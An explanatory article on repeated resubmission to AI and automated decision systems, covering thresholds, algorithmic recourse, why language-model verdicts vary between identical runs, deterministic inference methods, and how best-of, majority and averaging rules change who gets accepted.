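# Repeated resubmission to AI decision systems: recourse, gaming and what systems should reveal

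## How resubmission works

Banks, benefit agencies, employers, journals and social media platforms increasingly use software to decide, or help decide, whether to accept what people submit. People can often try again after a refusal. Resubmission means putting a case to a decision system more than once, whether unchanged, in different words or with new facts. The case can be a loan application, a research paper, a complaint or a post, and the sender may learn something from each answer that can be used in the next attempt.

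Resubmission differs from an appeal, in which a person claims that the first decision was wrong and asks for a fresh decision on the same case. People can resubmit without disputing the first decision, and their second attempt often goes to the same system that refused the first.

Several research fields each cover part of the subject. Studies of language models measure how much their answers vary. Strategic classification studies decision rules whose subjects spend money or effort changing their inputs to win acceptance. Model extraction means reconstructing a decision rule, exactly or approximately, from its answers to queries. Research on algorithmic recourse examines what people can do after they are refused.

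### Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

Many decision systems reduce a submission to one number, the score, and pass it if the score reaches a threshold. The textbook chapter *Classification* derives this design from statistical decision theory. Suppose a lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and lending to someone who defaults costs it as much as turning away someone who would repay. The best score is then the probability that the applicant will repay, given what the lender knows, and the best threshold is one half. If a default costs the lender more, the threshold should be higher. So an applicant can fail because of the lender's costs as well as her own finances. US lenders do something close to this with the FICO credit score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) gives 58 as the typical cut-off for loans at the best rates, with scores rescaled to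 run from 0 to 100.

An invented lender makes the geometry easier to see. It looks at only two facts, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and computes

score = income − 2 × debt

with a threshold of 30. An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $15,000 scores 50 − 30 = 20, ten points short. She could cross the threshold in several ways.

| Application | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
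|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first submitted | $50,000 | $15,000 | 20 | Refused |
| Higher income | $60,000 | $15,000 | 30 | Accepted |
| Less debt | $50,000 | $10,000 | 30 | Accepted |
| Some of each | $54,000 | $12,000 | 30 | Accepted |

On a chart with debt along the bottom and income up the side, the applications that score exactly 30 form a straight line called the decision boundary. The lender accepts applications on or above the line and refuses those below it. Someone with no debt needs an income of $30,000, and each $1,000 of debt raises the income she needs by $2,000.

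Benefit agencies often apply a list of rules instead of adding up points, and failing any one rule can be enough for rejection. Each rule sets its own boundary, and an applicant can be on the wrong side of two at once.

Chance can also affect the decision, either because the designers added it or because the model behind the score gives varying answers. Suppose the lender's score varied randomly by up to five points either way, with every amount equally likely. The applicant on 20 would still fail every time, since her score could reach at most 25. An applicant on 28 would pass three times in ten. The sharp cutoff becomes a band from 25 to 35, in which the same facts can lead to either decision.

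### Four ways to try again

The easiest response to a refusal is a rerun, in which the applicant sends exactly the same submission again. Since nothing about her or her paperwork has changed, a fixed rule will refuse her again. The wobbling score gives her another draw, so she might pass by luck if she is on 28, but not if she is on 20.

Rewording changes the words or layout of an application but keeps the facts. An applicant can't reword the two-number loan form, but she has plenty of room to reword a letter explaining how her debt arose. How much she deserves any resulting gain depends on why the new version does better. If the first letter buried a relevant fact in its last paragraph, a clearer one gives the system a better basis for deciding. But if the system simply scores certain phrases highly, an applicant who happens to use them gains an advantage unrelated to her ability to repay.

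She can also send variants to learn the rule. A probe is a submission sent at least partly for that purpose. For example, she might apply with an income of $58,000 and then with $62,000, to see where the answer changes. Neither figure has to be true, and she doesn't have to want the loan on those terms. The information she gains is useful only in a later submission. Probes aren't sharply distinct from honest second attempts, since those also teach the applicant something.

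Finally, she can change the facts. If she pays off $5,000 of debt and reapplies, she reaches the threshold, and she is probably a safer borrower as well. A change that makes a person better qualified is an improvement, while one that raises the score without making her better qualified is manipulation. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* gives the number of open bank accounts as an example of a feature people can manipulate to raise their FICO scores.

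Real attempts mix all four. A job applicant who finishes a course, rewrites her CV around it and sends it to the same employer has changed a fact and reworded the rest. If the system's answers vary, she also gets another draw. This mixing makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a second submission is gaming (roughly, strategic behaviour that gets people outcomes they do not merit).

### What comes back from each attempt

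The value of the next attempt depends a good deal on what the system sent back after the last one. A loan applicant who receives only a "no" learns that her point on the chart lies below the boundary, but not whether she missed by $1,000 or by $100,000, or whether her income or her debt caused the rejection.

She learns much more from a score. Say the lender returns 20 for her real application. She then submits an income of $51,000 with the same debt and gets 21. With an income of $50,000 and a debt of $16,000, she gets 18. If she knows that the lender uses a simple weighted sum, she can now work out the whole formula, in which each $1,000 of income adds one point and each $1,000 of debt takes away two. She still has to find the threshold, unless the lender publishes it. With only yes-or-no answers, she would need many more probes to learn the formula.

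The most common feedback after a refusal is a reason. US lenders must send refused applicants an "adverse action notice" with the principal reason. An applicant told "Your debt is too high" knows which feature matters, but not how far it has to fall. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proposed adding a list of exact changes, any of which would reverse the decision, such as cutting a current debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

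An applicant can also be given a true reason for a refusal, act on it and be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing whose assets exceed the $100,000 limit and who also own a home they could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. A language model, given the rules and the application, cited only the assets when it explained the refusal. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would then be refused for owning the home.

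The same problem appears beyond the housing rule. Arunkumar V examined every possible applicant profile in seven rule systems, taken from software access control and US benefit programmes, and tested whether a person could get a refusal reversed by changing only the facts in one correct reason, without changing the request. In six of the systems, at least 95% of refusals with two or more independent reasons could not be reversed this way. Such refusals were common. Under the food assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 refused profiles had several reasons. The count gives every possible profile equal weight, so it does not show how often real families face this problem.

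The same study scored 20 language models' explanations of refusals that had several reasons. The strongest commercial models cited enough facts to show how the refusal could be overcome in 92 to 99% of cases, while the weakest model did so in 23%. The weaker models did better when asked to list every rule that caused the refusal. Some repeat submissions therefore happen because the system gives only one obstacle at a time.

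Advice goes further than reasons, and often takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to differ for the decision to be favourable. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives three examples for a refused borrower: an income $10,000 higher, a credit score 50 points higher, or a term of 20 years instead of 10. The longer term changes the loan rather than the borrower, so whether it helps depends on whether she can accept the different loan.

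Even exact advice may leave out how to follow it. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) separate two questions that a refused applicant has: why the lender said no, and what she can do to get a yes. They count recourse as complete only when she can both understand the decision and act on it. An example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how the two answers can differ. A lender adds an applicant's salary to five times her bank balance and requires at least $225,000. She earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives $200,000. The nearest accepted profiles have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, so a counterfactual explanation would name one of those. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her savings, which brings her total to exactly $225,000.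 Advice based on the $100,000 salary ignores this link between salary and savings, and the raise it specifies is two and a half times as large as she needs.

All such advice can go out of date. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) states the usual assumption that the rule will be the same when the applicant comes back. That may not hold if a lender can fund only a limited number of loans. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) simulates this kind of competition, with a threshold that moves every round so that a fixed number of candidates get in. In the running example, the applicant could pay off her $5,000, return with a score of 30 and find the threshold at 33. If many applicants follow the same advice, their higher scores push the threshold up.

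### Why the question has grown

Free text gives people far more ways to try again than a form with two boxes, and language models now judge free text, even where nobody formally assigned them to do so. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were written entirely by AI. Older automation was more consistent because, as the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out, turning written rules into software fixes the rules and applies them the same way every time. A language model can give different answers to the same text, so resubmitting it unchanged is once again worth trying.

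Applicants have the same tools. A tailored letter used to take an evening, which limited how many anyone sent. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of message and application that now take almost no effort because of AI. The best evidence on this is a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. AI use raised an applicant's callback rate by 3.56 percentage points, a relative increase of 51%. Meanwhile, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and employers relied more on other signals, such as work history.

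Submission volume has also grown. arXiv, where many scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that authors used to face a practical limit on how fast they could produce papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. arXiv now allows each author two submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time (Gault, 2026). In Japan, patent applications reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, according to Naito. These counts include all submissions, and nobody has separated out the repeat attempts. They do show that producing another version takes far less effort than before, and the effort required used to limit repeat attempts too.

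Hiring more reviewers gives only temporary relief if the reviewing load keeps growing. In Naito's model, where the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling capacity offsets 2.6 years of growth. The growth rate is assumed rather than measured, but the result suggests why institutions under such pressure might use machines for more of the reading. Applicants could then resubmit to a system that doesn't tire and keeps no record of their earlier attempts unless someone designs it to.

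This raises two questions. The first is when repeated probing is a legitimate way to correct or improve a decision, and when it is gaming. The second is what a decision system should keep the same between attempts, leave to chance, and reveal. Each question is hard to answer without the other. The family that applied for public housing needed to hear about both obstacles at once, but a less honest applicant could use the same full list to learn exactly which facts to hide.

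## Why an identical submission can get a different answer

Unlike the invented lender's fixed formula, a language model can accept an applicant's letter on Monday and refuse the same letter on Tuesday. The difference can come from randomness the designers added, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, other people's submissions, or a change to the model. The applicant sees only the two answers, so they can't tell which of these caused the difference.

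### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 60% and "refuse" 40%, an identical submission will be refused four times in ten on average.

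A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds at 60 to 40. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, it takes the most probable token every time, so in theory every rerun should be identical.

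Models often write out reasoning before they decide, and each token of that reasoning is another random draw. For example, Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same request five times. The request included the public documents for a blood glucose meter and asked whether the maker had tested at least two meters with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. In one run the model quoted a study of ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In another it quoted a different study from the same document, with five meters and two measurements each, and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three runs it answered "Cannot determine", the only other answer the form allowed.

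### Measuring the flip rate

The flip rate is how often a decision changes after a change that should not matter, and researchers calculate it in several ways. If a model accepts a letter in seven runs out of ten, the flip rate is 30% when measured as the share of runs that went against the majority. It is 42% (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) when measured as the chance that two runs disagree. Some studies count the cases in which any run differed, so this letter counts the same as one accepted nine times out of ten. That count also rises as researchers add runs, so figures from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

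Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used the share of runs against the majority:

flip rate = 1 − (runs giving the most common verdict ÷ all runs)

Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared a pair of answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. They could pick either answer or declare a tie. The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were close to it. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight tasks and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten, while each model's flip rate exceeded 20% on eight tasks. GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate reached 56% on one reasoning task, which was possible because the models could declare a tie. Verdicts were mostly stable on factual questions and less stable on coding, writing and reasoning tasks.

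The study's design probably pushes these figures up. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the two answers also changed at random between runs, and GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever came first on 21 of the 29 tasks, so some of the 13.6% may reflect order as well as chance. But applicants have most reason to try again in close cases. When the models scored each answer separately, a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so work that averages 7.5 could pass a threshold of 8.

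The mean flip rate over ten runs per task fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero. Earlier studies show a similar drop, with the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1, according to *Reliability without Validity* (2026).

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the variation that remains when a model is fixed to one version and set to temperature zero. Four models each judged the same comparisons ten times. On a set of 500 user questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5 and 10%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. The order of the answers does not seem to explain this, since reversing it in a pilot moved one model's flip rate only from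 2.86% to 2.89%.

In models that return a choice and a probability directly, without writing an argument, the changes occur near the threshold, as they did with the invented lender's varying score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five passes over a set of chemistry answers. About 3% of the verdicts changed, and in every such case the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five such models made the same choice on all 50 items when asked twice, and the fifth did so on 96%, although most of their probabilities moved slightly.

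### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three digits might have to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, whose true total is 101.2.

| Order of addition | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100; the other two 0.4s vanish the same way | 100 |
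| In pairs | 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100; 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8; 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101 | 101 |

Real chips keep more digits, but a large language model needs billions of additions for every token it writes.

The order depends on how busy the server is. Servers process several people's requests together, as a batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a four-number sum like this one. If only one request is waiting, the chip has idle processors, so it splits the sum into pairs and adds both at once. With four requests waiting, each processor adds whole sums from left to right. The applicant's numbers are the same either way, but the rounding differs.

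Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. Engineers had usually blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a server that receives exactly the same set of requests again will normally give the same answers. Batch size changes with traffic from other users, which an applicant can neither see nor control. The text of those users' requests does not affect the applicant's answer.

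Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Rounding matters only where two tokens are nearly tied, but the chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues from. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that outputs often agreed for hundreds of tokens but hardly agreed after the first mismatch. If a model writes a page of reasoning before its verdict, any near-tie on that page can change the verdict.

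Suzuki tested whether this changes decisions by running an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single server and sending it 70 requests about medical devices, up to eight at a time. With ordinary arithmetic, the label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine") changed on five requests, and some part of the output changed on 58. When Suzuki fixed the order of addition and kept everything else the same, no output changed.

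Many current models don't offer temperature zero. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two online services, for a total of 14 deployments. Eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's four accepted it but ignore it, according to the company's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, and through Anthropic's service it still changed its label on four of 70 requests.

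### Other submissions in the same prompt

When a server batches separate requests, it keeps their contents apart. An operator can also save money by putting many submissions into one prompt and asking for a list of verdicts, but the model then writes each verdict with all the other submissions in its context. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, note that Anthropic recommends combining submissions this way for content moderation that need not happen in real time. They also cite a study in which the practice cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

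Xie and Alanwar tested whether a model's decision on an item changes when the item is graded alongside different ones. Five small open models graded the same 2,000 items per task in random groups of 25, and then again in new random groups. On two of the tasks, flagging harmful comments and marking students' short answers, the new grouping changed 11 to 22% of decisions. Relabelling the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%, and rounding noise alone changed at most 2.1%. Four larger models were more consistent, changing 6 to 15% of their decisions. On a much easier task, giving reviews star ratings, under 4% of the ratings crossed the threshold.

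A human marker accepted one student's answer, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance". One model marked it correct when grading it alone, partly correct in two of the groups and correct in a third, each time giving its verdict a probability of at least 85%. Even for items that the models graded with high confidence alone, the verdict changed between groups 6 to 21% of the time. High stated confidence therefore gives less protection against changes between groups than against changes between plain reruns.

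When a model judges submissions in a group, its decision on one is influenced by the text of the others and by the verdicts it has already written. Xie and Alanwar tested these influences separately by editing the prompt just before the model reached a chosen item. Swapping in the earlier verdicts from another group changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and swapping in only the other group's texts changed 9 to 26%.

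A check of overall accuracy would miss most of these changes. Suppose a model wrongly decides 20 cases out of 100 in one grouping and a different 20 in another. It is 80% accurate both times, but 40 people get different answers in the two groupings. In the study, the models' ability to separate good cases from bad stayed almost the same while up to a fifth of the decisions changed.

Small shifts in score also change more decisions than intuition suggests. If the other submissions nudge a score up or down a little, the decision flips only when the score was closer to the threshold than the size of the nudge. The number of such cases grows in proportion to the nudge. But statisticians usually report how much of the variance in scores something explains, and variance works in squares. Nudges a tenth as large as the overall spread of scores therefore account for only 1% of the variance. For bell-shaped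 scores with the threshold in the middle, Xie and Alanwar's model gives

share of decisions flipped = arccos(1 − D) ÷ π

where D is the share of variance that comes from the surroundings. A D of 1% flips 4.5% of decisions, and a D of 10% flips 14.4%. An operator who reads that the grouping explains 1% of the variance might well ignore it, and nearly one applicant in 20 would get a different answer because of it.

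The square root also limits how much voting helps. Xie and Alanwar had the models grade each group in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, but 52 to 60% of the flips remained, partly because reordering a group doesn't change which submissions are in it. They recommend grading ambiguous cases one per prompt. The extra cost can be small if the provider stores the shared instructions, because Anthropic, and OpenAI for its newer models, charge a tenth of the normal input price or less to reuse stored text that is long enough. Grading submissions individually doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, though. Where individual verdicts differed from the majority over many groups, the majority matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

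Employers can run into the same problem when they compare candidates side by side. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), models received four résumés and picked one to go forward, and the same qualifications led to different choices depending on the order of the résumés. A candidate who reapplies to such a system will probably appear among different rivals and at a different place in the list, which changes the prompt even if her résumé is identical.

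### Changes to the model

Operators usually rent a model from a provider and request it by name. The name may point to the newest version, so the model can change without any action by the operator. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the name "jev-latest" and did not record which version answered. Requesting a specific version helps until the provider withdraws it, as happened to an older Gemini model during Ayyagari's study.

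A model's behaviour can change even when its name does not. Suzuki ran each request five times a day on Gemini 3.8 Flash through each of Google's two services, and all five runs on a given day returned the same label. On the second day, one label had changed through one service and two through the other, although the model name was the same. Suzuki does not know why, and an outside user cannot tell whether a new version, a different chip or a change of software caused the difference.

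Operators can also change the outcome by editing their own instructions. Yagubyan wrote a second set of instructions with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 comparisons.

When answers vary only because of sampling noise, ten reruns in an afternoon all have the same odds of success. A model update may change those odds, so someone the old model refused every time might now pass every time, or the reverse.

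### Reruns in law, medicine and lending

Some of the best-known early evidence comes from law. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models which side should win each of 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They put each case to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5's answer changed at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o's on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5's on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard cases on purpose, and providers have since released several newer generations of all three models, so these figures are a poor guide to routine claims today.

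Suzuki's tests of October 2026 are the best evidence on current models. Each of the 14 deployments received 70 requests about blood glucose meters, five times a day for two days. Twelve deployments changed at least one label. The table shows the results within a single day and gives both figures where the two services differed.

| Model | Requests (of 70) whose label changed | Chance that two runs give different labels |
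|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 and 18 | 10% and 14% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 and 14 | 9% and 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 and 11 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 and 10 | 5% and 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 and 4 | 0% and 3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 and 1 | 0% and 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0% |

The zeros mean only that no change appeared in five runs. Suzuki could turn down the models' reasoning on eight deployments, and label changes became more common on seven of them. The reasons given for a label were less stable than the label. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's service, changed its label on 11 requests but cited different passages on 23. An applicant could therefore receive the same refusal twice with different evidence cited each time.

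Consistency also depends on how a system uses its model. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a medical triage system that works through written clinical guidelines. In ten runs of the same 50 patient scenarios, it gave the correct urgency level every time for 47. A version that searched the web instead of using the guidelines changed its answer on 13 scenarios, perhaps partly because the search results varied.

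*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) shows how similar totals can hide changes in individual decisions. GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records twice to decide which belonged in a research review. It found 261 of the 316 eligible records in one run and 262 in the other, but its decision changed on 94 of the 1,131 records (8.3%), and 29 eligible records got through in only one run. If the records had been job applicants, whether those 29 qualified people passed screening would have depended on which run the employer used.

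Evidence on lending is thinner. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) considers a bank that must show regulators that identical customers get identical decisions. At temperature zero, two small models repeated their output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so 12.5% of the time in a test with 16 runs per condition. These figures measure whether outputs were identical, so they don't show how many loan decisions would change.

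A system can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models the same 60 graduate economics problems five times at temperature zero. The answers changed on average 0.6 to 0.7 times per set of five runs, and the models got fewer than 60% of the unaltered problems right. When Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models' answers varied. Five identical refusals therefore show an applicant that the system is consistent on her case, but not necessarily that her case is weak.

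Refusals by chat models also vary between runs, as Larsen (2026) found in *The Instability of Safety*.

### Making the answer repeatable

Deterministic inference means running a trained model so that the same request always produces the same output. Thinking Machines proposed a method called batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. In the four-number example, the chip would always add in pairs, even when it is busy and splitting the sum only creates extra work. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Operators can keep the temperature above zero and still get repeatable outputs, as long as the random number generator starts from the same point for each request.

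Deterministic computation is slower, though estimates of how much vary widely. In Thinking Machines' own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. Suzuki saw running time increase by only 18%. Zhao and colleagues, working with much larger models, found that batch-invariant computation cut the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. One deterministic request can also slow the others that share its server. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and made one of them deterministic, output for the whole group fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

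Two methods that need less computation appeared in 2026. *LLM-42*, from Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate an answer at full speed, then recomputes short stretches of it in batches of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. Only requests that need repeatability go through the check, so an agency could use it for benefit decisions without slowing down its chatbot.

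*CORUN*, from Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast arithmetic and controls the size of the batch instead. The server processes each prompt on its own, then generates the answers in batches padded with dummy entries to keep their size constant. In one test, a single step took 19.4 milliseconds with normal arithmetic, 88.4 with batch-invariant arithmetic and 32.6 with *CORUN*. Overall, the system handled 15 to 324% more work than batch-invariant computation.

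Turning on a deterministic mode may still not remove all variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes offered by two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. They varied the batch size, how the server divided up the prompt, and whether it reused stored work. On one Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. On a small Gemma model, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. The tests compared the model's raw numbers down to the last bit, so many of these mismatches would never change a word, let alone a decision. But they show that server conditions can alter the arithmetic in other ways even when the effect of batch size is eliminated.

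Qin and colleagues built an alternative, also called Vosti, and used mathematical proof software to verify that it gives the same result under all these variations. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes.

All of these guarantees hold only if the hardware stays the same. Suzuki built a fully deterministic assessment system and then ran it on a different type of graphics chip, with the same software and settings. Of 776 labels, 34 changed. The new chip also changed some of the prompts, because it affected how the system retrieved passages from the documents, but 30 of the 34 changed labels came from identical prompts. An agency that replaces its chips can therefore change some decisions even if the model, the rules and the applications stay the same.

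## What each extra attempt is worth

The applicant who scores 28 with the invented lender, two points short of the threshold, passes three times in ten. Her chance of passing at least once is easiest to find by working out how often she fails every time. One attempt fails with probability 0.7, two in a row with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and five in a row with probability 0.17. So she has an 83% chance of at least one acceptance in five tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent (the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next), then

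chance of at least one acceptance in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are unlimited and independent, even a very weak application eventually gets through. With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one acceptance.

### Best of five or majority of five

Suppose a system accepts qualified applicants 90% of the time and unqualified ones 10% of the time. 1,000 people apply, half of them qualified. If everyone gets one try, the system accepts 450 qualified people and 50 unqualified ones, so 90% of those accepted are qualified.

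If everyone gets five tries and only the best result counts, practically all 500 qualified people get in, but each unqualified person now has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5), so 205 of them get in too. The qualified share of those accepted falls to 71%. The system could instead require at least three acceptances out of the same five answers. A qualified applicant manages that 99.1% of the time and an unqualified one 0.9% of the time, so the system accepts 496 qualified people and four unqualified ones, which raises the qualified share to over 99%. The rule for counting attempts therefore matters more than the number of attempts, which is five in both cases.

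Counting the best result lets in qualified people whom the system wrongly refused, and nearly all of that benefit comes from the first retry. The second attempt lets in 45 of the 50 qualified people who failed the first time, along with 45 unqualified people. The third adds about five qualified people and 41 unqualified ones, and later attempts add almost only unqualified people. An agency that hands out food assistance might accept one unqualified person for each qualified one on the second attempt, since refusing an eligible family does serious harm, but a lender that loses far more from a default than from a missed customer probably wouldn't.

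If the system produces scores, it can also average them. The table gives the chance of acceptance for the applicant on 28, who should fail, and for another on 32, who should pass.

| Rule | Applicant on 28 | Applicant on 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 70% |
| Best of five | 83% | over 99% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 84% |
| Average of five | 6% | 94% |

Averaging does better than a majority vote here because it uses each score's distance from the threshold, which a vote discards.

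When a decision is yes or no and people can choose when to stop, counting only the last attempt gives the same result as counting the best, because people stop as soon as they pass. Counting only the last attempt is stricter when the outcome is a grade, because someone who retakes to improve a decent grade may end up with a worse one.

### When the answers are not independent

In the calculations above, every applicant of the same kind has the same chance on every try, but measured flip rates suggest that most submissions get the same answer nearly every time and a minority vary a lot. Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 applicants always get the right answer, and the other 200, half of them qualified, have a 50% chance of getting it on each try. With one attempt, the totals are exactly the same as before.

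| Rule | Independent tries: qualified / unqualified accepted | Mostly stable answers: qualified / unqualified accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 450 / 50 | 450 / 50 |
| Best of five | 500 / 205 | 497 / 97 |
| Majority of five | 496 / 4 | 450 / 50 |

When most answers are stable and the rest could go either way, best-of-five does less damage, because most unqualified people fail however often they try. Majority voting doesn't help, because the majority of five fair coin tosses is as random as a single toss. An operator who hopes to fix an inconsistent system by voting therefore needs to know whether its errors are spread thinly over all cases or concentrated in the ones that could go either way.

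Each refusal can also help predict the result of the next attempt. If tries are independent, an unqualified applicant who has failed four times still has a 10% chance on the fifth. If the system's answers are mostly stable, her chance is below 1%, because four refusals in a row make it very likely that she is one of the people the system always refuses.

Retrying doesn't help when the system makes the same error every time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI system that examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University about programs they had written. One component reviewed the code, and on the third exercise it took points off 148 of 216 submissions for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. When the researchers ran this component five times on each of 49 submissions, its scores for the same submission never differed by more than three points,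 so resubmitting the code would almost certainly have brought the same deduction. The error led to thirteen appeals to human staff, and the course then added seven points to the code score of every affected student, whether or not they had appealed.

### Two committees for the same paper

The best measurement of what a second attempt is worth comes from human judges. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees each, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. One committee accepted 206 and the other 195. Both accepted 99, and at least one accepted 302. Compared with using a single committee, accepting every paper that either committee approved would therefore increase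 acceptances by about half, while requiring both to approve would cut them by about half.

The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. A paper that one committee rejected still had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, or about one in seven, while a paper that one committee accepted had a 49.4% chance. If the two decisions had been unrelated, both figures would have been about 23%, so a rejection did carry some information about the paper. When the organisers asked senior reviewers about the split decisions, the reviewers described the paper as borderline in 48% of their answers.

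If the committees had been more selective, the result of a second attempt would have depended more on chance. They recommended 29 and 25 papers for a talk or other special prominence, and agreed on three.

When the two committees disagreed on a paper, the conference counted the better verdict unless the other committee had found a fatal flaw. This added 92 papers to the programme. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the same rule in the 2014 version of the experiment, which covered about 170 papers. Nobody knows which of the 92 deserved to get in, because no independent measure of a paper's quality exists. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not think the extra papers meaningfully lowered the conference's quality.

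Having two chances also changed how authors behaved. Authors outside the experiment withdrew their papers after the first reviews at a 45% higher rate than those inside it. Some authors with two sets of reviews wrote a careful reply only to the more favourable committee, which may have lowered the other committee's opinion and made the verdicts look less consistent.

### Counting rules for test retakes

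US universities have dealt with repeated attempts for decades, because applicants can take the SAT and ACT admission tests more than once. Suppose a student scores 700 in maths and 600 in verbal at her first sitting, then 620 and 690 at her second. Her totals are 1,300 and 1,310. A university that counts the best sitting uses 1,310, and one that averages uses 1,305. One that superscores, taking the best result in each section, uses 700 + 690 = 1,390, which is 80 points above her better sitting.

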